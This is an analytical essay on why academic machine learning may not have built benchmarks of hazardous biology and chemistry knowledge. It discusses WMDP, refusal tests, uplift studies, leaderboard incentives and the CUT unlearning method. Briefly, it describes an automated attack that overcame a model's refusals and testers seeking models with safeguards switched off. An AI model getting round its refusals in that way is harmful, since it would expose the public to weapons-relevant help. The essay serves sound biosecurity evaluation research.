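# Barriers to academic benchmarks of hazardous scientific knowledge

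## What these benchmarks measure and what the claim about academia says

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks test ordinary abilities, such as recognising objects in photographs, solving mathematics problems or answering questions about law. A few test whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can correctly answer questions in biology or chemistry that bear on making a weapon. A widely used example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024).

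One claim is that academic machine learning, left to its own incentives, would not have produced such tests, because the work earns little credit, needs outside experts, may break the law and creates material that is dangerous to publish. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "benchmark", "academia" and "would not have" mean.

### How a question-and-answer benchmark works

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list four parts of a standard benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Their simplest example is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, where the problem is to identify each digit. Current methods get about 99.87% right, so the test no longer separates good models from better ones, which researchers call saturation.

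With language models the training half usually drops out, because the models arrive already trained. What remains is a list of questions and an answer key, the verified correct answers. The tester puts each question to the model and compares the reply with the key. If there are $n$ questions, $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer and $f(x_i)$ the model's reply, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

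where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is trivial. The expensive part is the $y_i$, since somebody has to know each answer and somebody else ought to check it.

A score is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would produce. With four choices per question, as in WMDP, it is 25%. On a 100-question test, a guesser's results scatter around 25 with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a model that scores 30 may know nothing. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is $k + (1-k)/4$, and a score of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of the material. This overestimates the knowledge of a model that can rule out two implausible options, because its guesses are right more often than blind ones. Other formats have a lower chance level. In most of the tests in *LLM Novice Uplift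 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the model had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would get a list of four entirely right one time in 16, and a list of ten one time in 1,024.

The score is also reliable only if the model has not seen the test before. If the questions and answer key are on a public web page, a later model may have been trained on them, and its score would then reflect memorization of the test. Publishing a benchmark can therefore make it less reliable for later models, even when the subject is harmless.

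### What makes knowledge hazardous

Hazardous knowledge is scientific or technical knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm. This excludes a lot of disturbing material, such as histories of weapons programmes that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, but it might include a mundane practical detail about a laboratory method that a would-be attacker lacks. Much of this knowledge is also dual use, meaning that the same facts can serve both vaccine research and weapons development.

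Specialists can sort topics by danger, but the boundary between dangerous and benign topics isn't sharp. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides 542 biology requests into three sets. The team thought models should refuse general users' requests on the most dangerous topics (249 requests) and on topics that belonged with vetted scientists (149), but should answer the remaining 144, which were benign. Many of the benign requests are deliberately close to the boundary, which the team describes as "a gradient, not a solid line".

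### Capability benchmarks, refusal tests and uplift studies

People often confuse two kinds of test, and an invented example shows the difference. Suppose a guild of magicians wants to keep one trick secret, the vanishing teapot, and worries about chatbots.

A magicians' guild could write a capability benchmark, which tests whether a model can answer correctly or do the task. One question might be "At what moment does the teapot leave the table?", with four options. The guild needs an answer key to score the replies. Only someone who performs the trick can supply the key, and anyone who reads it learns part of the secret.

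Or the guild could write a refusal test, which checks whether a model declines. Each test item is a request, such as "Explain how the vanishing teapot works." A judge notes whether the reply contains an explanation. A confident but wrong explanation still counts as a failure to refuse. The judge doesn't need to know how the trick is done, and the test has no answer key that could be stolen.

BioTIER works in this second way. Three small language models vote on whether a reply contains the substance of what the user requested, regardless of its accuracy. The 52 models tested correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of risky requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on requests drawn from public biological databases. The requests come in matched groups of three that keep the task wording constant and change only the biological target and its risk class.

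Refusal tests are easier to build because they need no answer key, but they still face the other difficulties. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the BioTIER requests, and each request went through three rounds of expert review. The team also withheld the name of one theme on which nearly every model failed to refuse, since naming it would point readers to the gap. People also disagree about what a model ought to refuse. Capability benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because a chemistry question has a right answer, though it may be hard to find someone who knows it. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, none of whom worked on weapons. One, who worked on mental health, reported that even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

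The two measurements can also distort each other. A model that refuses every question on a capability benchmark gets a very low score, even if it could have answered them all correctly. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, counted refusals as zeros when testing models on one virology design task. A tester who wants to measure knowledge therefore has good reason to ask for a version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

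Neither kind of test has people attempt a task. An uplift study does, and it measures how much better they do with an AI model than without it. The guild would give a chatbot to fifty apprentices, leave another fifty with only the library, and count how many in each group could make a teapot vanish. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran such a study for Amazon. Their paper, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, defines uplift as the increase in a non-expert's ability over what public tools alone allow. The comparison group matters most, because a model that recites what any search engine returns may score well on a benchmark and give no uplift.

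Results from uplift studies and benchmarks can differ widely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use language models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks, which 5.2% of the first group and 6.6% of the second did. The difference was not significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later pooled analysis estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. These findings are compatible because laboratory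 work requires much more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain with their hands and seldom write down, than solving problems on a screen does. Both teams used models from 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken.

Benchmarks are still used despite the criticism that they are only indirect evidence, mainly because they cost less than uplift studies and testers can rerun them on every new model. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to trust costs millions.

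### Who counts as academic

Academic machine learning means university research groups, their conferences, and the credit system of papers, citations, and jobs that rewards them. This definition becomes less clear when applied to the people who write the papers.

The WMDP paper lists 21 affiliations: fifteen universities, two nonprofits and four companies. Both lead authors are affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, and one is also affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The two senior advisers come from that nonprofit and from the company Scale AI. Other teams are just as mixed, or hardly academic at all. Zhang and colleagues worked at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. Everyone who wrote BioTIER works at SecureBio, and one of them also has a post at a Brazilian university. Two private firms wrote the *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating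 Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025).

Attempts to count academic research define it in incompatible ways. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences and found that universities and companies had written 1,919 of them together, about 9%. It treats only companies as industry, so a nonprofit such as the Center for AI Safety counts as academic. By contrast, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), excludes some university work. Its author guesses that perhaps a third of dedicated AI safety work happens at universities, but counts that work as non-academic.

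Individuals can also belong both to academia and to groups outside it. Two of the five developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed had substantial experience in both universities and companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers built a separate community where young people can find training and funding and publish work outside the usual journals and conferences. A doctoral student can work at a university and look to that community for approval.

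Because the claim is about incentives, the affiliations listed on a paper do little to settle it. It is more useful to know who proposed the project, who paid the experts, and whose approval the authors stood to gain.

### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in full, the case runs as follows.

1. Academic credit goes to benchmarks of general capability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and noted that benchmarking grew up around maximising what models can do. Few laboratories want to advertise first place in weapons knowledge.
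2. The questions need scarce experts. Computer scientists cannot write or check them alone, and the people who can are expensive. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop.
3. The correct answers are unsafe to publish, while the field expects publication. Even the forum post that defends academia concedes "a strong dogma about automatic disclosure of all work".
4. The law adds risk. Some technical information falls under export controls, and the WMDP team had outside lawyers help review its questions before release.
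5. Nothing inside academia would have overcome all this.

Therefore academic machine learning, left to itself, would not have built benchmarks of hazardous knowledge.

The first four premises describe burdens, and academics often take on heavy burdens when they get something in return. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 5, which is also the hardest to support because it concerns what no professor, funder or committee would have done. Premise 5 is also ambiguous about what counts as outside help. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace modern benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, pressed the researchers it funded to compete on shared tasks. If money and pressure from a government agency count as outside help, then academia "left to itself" might not have developed its benchmarking culture, and the claim would not be specific to weapons.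 The claim is interesting only if academia "left to itself" still has its ordinary funders and lacks only the nonprofits, companies and government offices that set out to measure this particular danger.

Premise 3 describes a barrier only if researchers care about information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. The same forum post lists inattention to such hazards among the possible harms of academic safety work. Inattentive academics would not have held back, and they might have built the benchmark and posted the answers, which would be a worse outcome than the one the argument predicts.

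Premises 2 and 3 also depend on the answer key. They apply strongly to capability benchmarks but only weakly to refusal tests, so a university group that publishes a refusal test does not refute the argument. Incentives also change. The forum post's author expected that prestige, social proof and herding around the agendas of leading researchers could one day draw more academics into safety than the dedicated community ever had. If that is right, premise 1 was true at one time but may stop being true, so the conclusion should be limited to a stated period.

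### Never, later, or weaker

"Would not have built them" covers at least three conclusions, each of which needs its own version of premise 5.

The boldest version of the claim is that academia would never have built such benchmarks. A single capability benchmark on hazardous science would disprove it, if the benchmark had a real answer key and a university group had started it for its own reasons and paid for it from ordinary grants. Supporting evidence is much harder to find. Finding no such benchmark in the published literature is only weak evidence, because a group that took the danger seriously might have kept its benchmark private. The field is also too young to show that academia would never have built one.

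A more modest version of the claim is that academia would have built these benchmarks, but later. The useful evidence here is when university groups first began comparable work, whether their interest was already growing, and whether the cost of expert questions was falling. Commenters argued over a similar point under Dylan Matthews's *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), a forum essay about early concern over AI. One thought that companies would have done much of the same safety research anyway, because customers dislike products nobody can explain. Another granted that some of the work would have happened regardless, but answered that "happening earlier is still better". That reply has some force for benchmarks. SecureBio observes that a benchmark typically saturates after a few generations of models, so a delay that long could take up the whole period in which a given test would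 have been informative.

Another possibility is that academia would have built weaker benchmarks, perhaps at about the same time. This may be the most plausible of the three, because premises 2 to 4 all give a cautious researcher reason to prefer textbook questions, which need no specialist and raise no legal concerns. One could test this by comparing the benchmarks built by university groups with those built by mixed teams on how many experts checked each question, how close the questions came to real hazards, how soon models saturated the benchmarks, and whether scores tracked anything that people could do. A low score on a demanding benchmark is some reassurance that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, but an easy benchmark stops providing that reassurance once every model scores highly on it, which soon happens.

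The "later" and "weaker" claims can both be true, and someone who rejects "never" may accept either. All three are claims about a history that did not happen. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, another forum post, imagines a larger change to the past, in which the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky never spoke to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and its author is wary of building "castles of reasoning on fictional evidence". The real record is also flawed as evidence, because any university group that began a benchmark of hazardous knowledge after WMDP appeared in 2024 had a published example to copy and a ready audience. What academics did, or failed to do, before then is better evidence of what they would have done alone.

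## How leaderboards reward general capability

The first premise of the argument is that the credit a university researcher gets for writing a test depends on what other people later do with it. A researcher who spends a year writing the questions gives up other work they could have done in that time.

### How a benchmark earns its makers credit

Suppose a doctoral student writes 2,000 questions about reading railway timetables and publishes them with a leaderboard. Groups that build models need to show that a new model beats the old ones, and one group decides that timetables are a reasonable test of planning. Its model gets the highest score so far, so the group reports the score in its paper and cites the student. The next group now has a score to beat, and if it leaves timetables out, reviewers may suspect that its model did badly. So it runs the test too, and the student gets another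 citation. Eventually, companies quote timetable scores when they announce new models, and the student gets job offers.

Researchers have an incentive to raise benchmark scores. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, call better benchmark results a form of "scientific capital" that researchers seek and use to rank one another. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method should beat the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. The rewards can be very large. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024 for models that predict protein structures, which had become well known for far outperforming earlier methods on a long-running benchmark challenge.

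Some evidence links leaderboards to adoption. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results from 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. This doesn't prove that leaderboards cause popularity, because a team that expects attention is more likely to set one up. The popular datasets also suited more kinds of task, and more of them came from famous companies and universities.

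When a benchmark's questions bear on making a weapon, a group whose model gets the top score has nothing to boast about and may have to explain the result. The bottom score is not worth advertising either, since anyone could match it with a program that picks answers at random. Most groups therefore have little reason to run the test and report their results, so whoever built the benchmark gets few citations.

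A developer has little reason to advertise a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, but one that worries about misuse may still run the test as a warning system. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents of five leading developers and found that all five reported MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic also reported tests from SecureBio. But a developer worried about misuse may keep its results private, in which case the test gets no citation. Li and colleagues said they released WMDP partly because developers' own hazard evaluations were mostly private, so outside researchers couldn't build on them.

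### What the field valued up to 2020

The best-known evidence about what machine learning rewards comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the paper presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them, ending with 59.

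Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers. Generalization appeared in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Sixty-eight percent of the papers mentioned no societal need that the work might serve. Ninety-eight did not mention possible harm, one mentioned it in passing and one discussed it. Pairs of readers checked 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time about the values in a sentence, but their agreement about which values appeared in a paper was only moderate after correction for chance. This hardly matters for a difference as large as the one between the 96 papers that valued performance and the two that mentioned possible harm.

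The numbers are less clear as evidence about incentives, because Birhane and colleagues read only highly cited papers and did not compare them with uncited ones, which may have praised performance just as much. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of coding to many more abstracts, but leaves to future work whether values correlate with citations or funding. The finding about harm is mainly evidence about researchers' attention. If only two in a hundred leading papers mention a possible harm, researchers in the field are unlikely to think of measuring one, whatever the rewards. Birhane and colleagues' sample also ends in 2019, when language models had little dangerous knowledge to measure.

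A second line of research counts which datasets people use. Koch and colleagues analysed 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning results, and sorted them into 133 communities by task, such as face recognition or sentiment analysis. For each community they calculated a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses $n$ datasets, $x_i$ is the number of times it uses dataset $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

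$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The team multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. The result is 0 when a community uses all its datasets equally and 1 when it uses only one. A community that used four datasets 26, 7, 4 and 3 times would get 0.60, the median that Koch and colleagues found for 2020. Using a statistical model, they estimated the rise since 2015 at 0.113. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

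So a newcomer's benchmark was unlikely to be widely used, whatever its subject. Ott and colleagues also found that only 51% of 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision had results from three or more dates. That figure is probably too low, since Papers With Code captured about a third of record-setting results by the team's estimate, but a great many benchmarks clearly saw little use.

Language research was a partial exception, because concentration grew more slowly there. The median language community borrowed its datasets from other tasks 27.4% of the time, compared with 57.8% across all communities. Language researchers also made more datasets for their own purposes. Koch and colleagues suggest this may be because text is easier to collect and label. A test of hazardous knowledge is a language task, so it would have arrived in the part of the field that was most open to new tests.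 Concentration is therefore a weaker explanation for the absence of such a test than it would seem from the headline figures.

### Which benchmarks reach print now

More recent surveys show that the field now publishes far more benchmarks, on a wider range of subjects. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used a language model to classify 104,482 papers from 22 conferences. Benchmark papers made up 10.07% of each year's papers in 2022 and 18.16% in 2025, though the 2025 data were incomplete. Those shares equal about 1,700 and 3,300 papers. The most common benchmark subjects were language models, systems that combine text with images, and complex reasoning. Across all research topics, however, safety and robustness were growing fastest.

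Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined fewer papers more closely. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences up to 2024, used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, and gave the rest to 29 specialists, who kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 18.5% covered reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation. The alignment category includes contested qualities such as harmlessness, so it isn't a count of hazard benchmarks. Still, it contains about 36 papers, more than code generation, which has obvious commercial value. About half of the 445 papers came from purely academic teams and most of the others from teams that mixed academics with industry, so universities had plenty of people willing to build benchmarks, including some on safety.

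Publishing a test does not ensure that developers will use it. Prandi and colleagues noticed that the five developers reported specialised safety tests less often than tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They had a language model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The six benchmarks were mostly popular general ones and did not include the SecureBio tests, so these gaps show what the popular tests leave out, not that nobody had written a test for those risks.

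### Safety scores that rise and fall with capability

If developers prefer rising scores, they probably favour safety benchmarks on which a more capable model automatically looks safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding such benchmarks. They use the title word to mean presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with a table of models' scores on twelve general benchmarks, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. Then they found the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's position along this component is its capabilities score. Among the 26 chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. Finally, they correlated the capabilities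 scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, using Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps.

An invented example with five models and two general benchmarks is small enough to do by hand.

| Model | General quiz | Maths test | Capabilities score | Hazard quiz accuracy | Hazard safety score | Fairness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.89 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
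| B | 45 | 20 | −1.17 | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 75 | 30 | 0.67 | 45 | 55 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.89 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The quiz has mean 60 and standard deviation 15.8, so model A's score of 40 is rescaled to −1.26. Its maths score of 10 is rescaled to −1.41. Because there are only two benchmarks and their scores rise together, the first principal component weights them equally. The capabilities score is therefore the sum of the rescaled scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$, which is −1.89 for A.

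On the hazard quiz, a high accuracy is bad news. To get a score on which higher means safer, subtract the accuracy from 100. Now rank the models from lowest to highest on each measure. By capability, A to E rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. By hazard safety they rank 5, 4, 2, 3, 1. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.90$$

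The fairness test ranks the models 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, and the same formula gives a correlation of 0.30, which Ren and colleagues would write as 30%. They call anything below 40% low, so they would conclude that fairness in this example is mostly separate from capability.

About half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on either just by training a bigger model.

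WMDP's safety scores, by contrast, correlated negatively with general capability, at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues inverted accuracy, as in the example, so that a higher score meant a safer model. Without this inversion, the biology correlation is +87.5%, which means that models with more general ability also answered more of the hazard questions correctly. The negative sign therefore reflects a safety score that gets worse as developers make models more capable in the usual way, not a defect in the benchmark.

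*Safetywashing* concludes that hazard benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing. Nine of the twelve people who wrote it had also worked on WMDP, so readers may want to discount that conclusion a little, but the correlations rest on published code and anyone can recalculate them. The correlations support the first premise quite well. A developer that reports WMDP every year, and does nothing else, will publish a steadily worsening safety record. WMDP rankings are also rarely surprising, because a model's general ability roughly predicts its place. The benchmark's value lies in the score itself, which interests someone deciding whether to release a model much more than someone trying to show that one method beats another.

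### Bias benchmarks and citations without adoption

One objection is that researchers built many tests of bias and toxicity, even though those didn't reward capability either. Ren and colleagues measured correlations with capability of −37.3%, 28.5% and 33.2% for three bias benchmarks, all low by their standard. According to Prandi and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic included one of the three, BBQ, in their reports. If a test can spread without favoring the most capable model, the incentives cannot be as strict as the first premise implies.

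The objection refutes the crude premise that academics build only tests of general ability. But a developer can boast of a good result on a bias benchmark, unlike on a plain hazard quiz, and that difference matters for credit. BBQ also prevents a model from scoring well just by always declining to guess. Half of it consists of ambiguous stories, such as one in which an old man and a young man wait for a bus and the model must say which of them forgot his ticket. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half adds the missing fact, so a model that still declines to guess gets those questions wrong.

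The later use of BBQ shows how strongly capability influences what gets reported. Scores on the half with the missing fact added have a 76.8% correlation with capability, because those questions mostly test reading comprehension. The BBQ paper presented that half as a control, but Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting it as a measure of safety.

A different objection is that any new benchmark can bring citations, even if nobody runs it. Ott and colleagues found good evidence for this while checking how complete their data were. They picked 20 benchmark datasets at random, which together with the papers citing them came to 7,595 papers, or roughly 380 per dataset. They then read 365 of the citing papers. Only a small fraction reported any result on the dataset they cited, and just 14 reported a new record. Most of the citations apparently came from papers that only mentioned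 the dataset, perhaps as background.

This weakens the story of the timetable student, whose citations all came from people competing for a high score. A hazard benchmark could be cited often without anyone competing on it, because every paper on AI misuse needs something to cite when it introduces the problem. NeurIPS had also begun to reward such work directly, with a new track for datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that changing the rewards would be enough without money for less wealthy institutions. By 2024 even the label "safety" had some value, and Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the reasons researchers attach it to ordinary capability research.

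These objections show that a hazard benchmark could have earned its makers respectable credit, but not that it was worth the expense. If nearly any benchmark brings citations, a sensible researcher picks a cheap one, and cheap options are common. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing benchmarks, at least in part. A hazard benchmark, by contrast, needs new questions from expensive specialists.

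### How unlearning made a low score worth winning

WMDP set up a competition in which the aim was to score low. A contestant has to take a capable model and bring its accuracy on WMDP down towards the 25% that guessing would give, while keeping its scores on ordinary tests where they were. The second condition prevents a model that guesses randomly on every test from winning. Changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest is called unlearning. Research on unlearning began several years before WMDP appeared, but most of that earlier work was about privacy and tried to remove particular records or facts.

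Li and colleagues also supplied a first entry, a method called CUT. To see how it works, imagine that the magicians' guild wants a model to forget stage magic. When a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its internal activations. CUT feeds the original model two sentences, "You are a novice at stage magic" and "You are an expert at stage magic", and subtracts the activations for the expert sentence from those for the novice sentence. The difference, $h$, is a direction that points roughly from expertise towards ignorance. The method then retrains the model on texts about magic so that its activations move in that direction. On unrelated texts, it penalises any change. Let $M_0$ stand for the activations of the original model and $M$ for those of the model in training. The quantity to minimise is

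$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|M(x) - (M_0(x) + c\,h)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|M(x) - M_0(x)\big\|^2$$

where $c$ sets how hard to push and $\alpha$ sets how much to protect everything else. For WMDP, the texts to forget were research papers on biology and documents on cybersecurity, and the texts to retain came from Wikipedia. The rules of the competition assumed no access to the test questions, because a useful method has to remove a whole area of knowledge and not just 4,157 answers.

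The team tested CUT and three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download. MT-Bench measures how well a model holds a conversation, and higher scores are better.

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5 | 7.33 | 65.5 | 42.9 |
| LLMU | 45.2 | 1.00 | 59.5 | 38.2 |
| SSD | 41.5 | 5.48 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
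| SCRUB | 53.7 | 7.09 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| CUT | 57.0 | 7.20 | 29.3 | 24.9 |

CUT lowered the model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. After correction for blind guessing, the share of the material it knew fell from 54% to 6%. Its MMLU score fell much less, from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU barely reduced the hazard score and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. On a larger model, Yi-34B, CUT lowered the biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%, but MMLU fell more than it had on the smaller model, from 72.9% to 69.0%.

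The average MMLU score does not show that unlearning affected some subjects more than others. Scores on college biology and college computer science held up, but scores on virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the material being unlearned, dropped sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Wikipedia text, which did not enable the method to separate introductory virology from hazardous virology. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

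They also tested whether the altered model still held the knowledge in hidden form. A simple classifier, trained on the model's activations to pick out the right answers, did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that overcame the original Yi-34B's refusals in under 50 steps produced gibberish from the altered model even after 2,500. The attack used one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so it illustrates the altered model's resistance more than it measures it.

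The design of the contest matters more for incentives than how well CUT performed. The credit system rewards results like those in the table above. The table has a best result that the next group can try to beat with a free model and modest computing power, and whoever beats it has to cite WMDP. A high score, which would otherwise embarrass a model's developer, is also useful here because a model with a lot of hazardous knowledge gives an unlearning method more to remove.

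### Absence, delay or low priority

If a change in the rules could lead researchers to compete on hazardous knowledge, then incentives alone probably would not have prevented such a benchmark permanently. The change required no idea from outside machine learning. BBQ already paired a score to improve with a control against trivial ways of improving it, and unlearning researchers already measured what a model forgot against what it kept. University groups therefore had all the methods they needed.

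Delay is more plausible, but hard to establish. Most of the warnings about language models and weapons that Li and colleagues cite date from 2023, and WMDP came out in 2024. Academics therefore had about a year to see the need and respond before someone else did, and a field can easily take that long to respond to anything. The later growth of safety research doesn't show whether academics were slow, because WMDP may have caused some of it.

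The evidence best fits the explanation that academics gave benchmarks of hazardous knowledge a low priority. Tests of reasoning and general knowledge offered more users and a score that developers liked to quote. Bias benchmarks and the 36 or so papers on alignment show that academics would still build something else when they cared about it and could afford it. A benchmark of hazardous knowledge was likely to earn some credit, but less than a cheaper project. Because expert questions are expensive, low priority may be enough to leave a test unbuilt for years. In that case, incentives would explain only part of the delay, and the expense would explain the rest.

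## Why the questions need biosecurity and chemistry experts

In an afternoon, a computer scientist can write a program that asks a model questions and counts the correct answers. But writing the questions requires someone who knows the science, and some of the decisions involved require someone who also knows how people have tried to misuse it. Few of these experts work in computer science departments.

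### From a threat to a question

A benchmark of hazardous knowledge needs biosecurity and chemistry experts to choose its questions. Questions about facts found in any library book would not measure the knowledge that causes concern. The real difficulty of a procedure might be its timing or a detail of technique, and only someone who has watched beginners fail would know which.

A threat model describes who might attack and what steps they would have to take. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants draw up threat models for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and based the WMDP questions on them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends that threat models draw on past bioterrorist attempts as well as on new technology. It also favours tasks that match the successive steps of an attack, because the scores can then be combined to estimate how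 far an AI model could get.

The guild then needs wrong answers that look right. If the question is "At what moment does the teapot leave the table?", an outsider might include "at midnight" and "never" among the options. A model would rule both out and have an even chance of guessing right. A magician would offer the moments that audiences usually suspect, which requires knowing the common mistakes as well as the right answer.

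A second expert should check the answer key, preferably one who trained elsewhere, because experts trained in different places may use different methods, which can make two of the options correct. At least two experts from different organisations checked every WMDP question.

Finally, someone has to decide whether outsiders may see the question at all, since the answer options alone reveal that timing matters. This requires knowing what an attacker already has and still lacks, which takes more knowledge than answering the question does. Li and colleagues gave each biology and chemistry question to two additional experts solely to judge its sensitivity, and dropped questions as a result. A single question could therefore need five specialists, including a writer, two checkers and two judges of sensitivity.

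Choosing what to ask is probably the hardest of these jobs to fill. A virologist knows what goes wrong in a laboratory but may know nothing about how armed groups choose targets or avoid the police, while a historian of terrorism may understand armed groups but not laboratory work. Hardly anyone has practical experience of both. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) admit that, to their knowledge, nobody who develops these benchmarks has planned or built a biological weapon. Benchmark makers therefore reason from past cases, and a more motivated attacker may think of a route they missed.

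### Know-how that seldom reaches paper

Published papers are the easiest source of questions, and many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers. Li and colleagues concede that models had probably trained on the same papers and might answer from memory. Tacit knowledge is harder to test because there is usually no paper to draw questions from.

In October 2026, SecureBio published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Bostock and Mak that describes three kinds of tacit knowledge: expert judgement that a person could write down but usually doesn't, muscle memory, and knowledge that belongs to a team and its shared routines.

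A written test can measure expert judgement, but it takes effort to write. According to Cai in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, test-takers in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test read about a laboratory problem and say which factors the experimenter should change. A harmless equivalent would be to show a baker a loaf that has risen on only one side and ask whether to change the yeast, the flour or the shelf. To write such a question, an expert has to remember a failure, work out its cause, and put into words something she would normally just notice. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), credits the test to "dozens of expert virologists". Cai reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on questions in the virologist's own narrow field, so at least some know-how that experts regard as unwritten must be recoverable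 from text.

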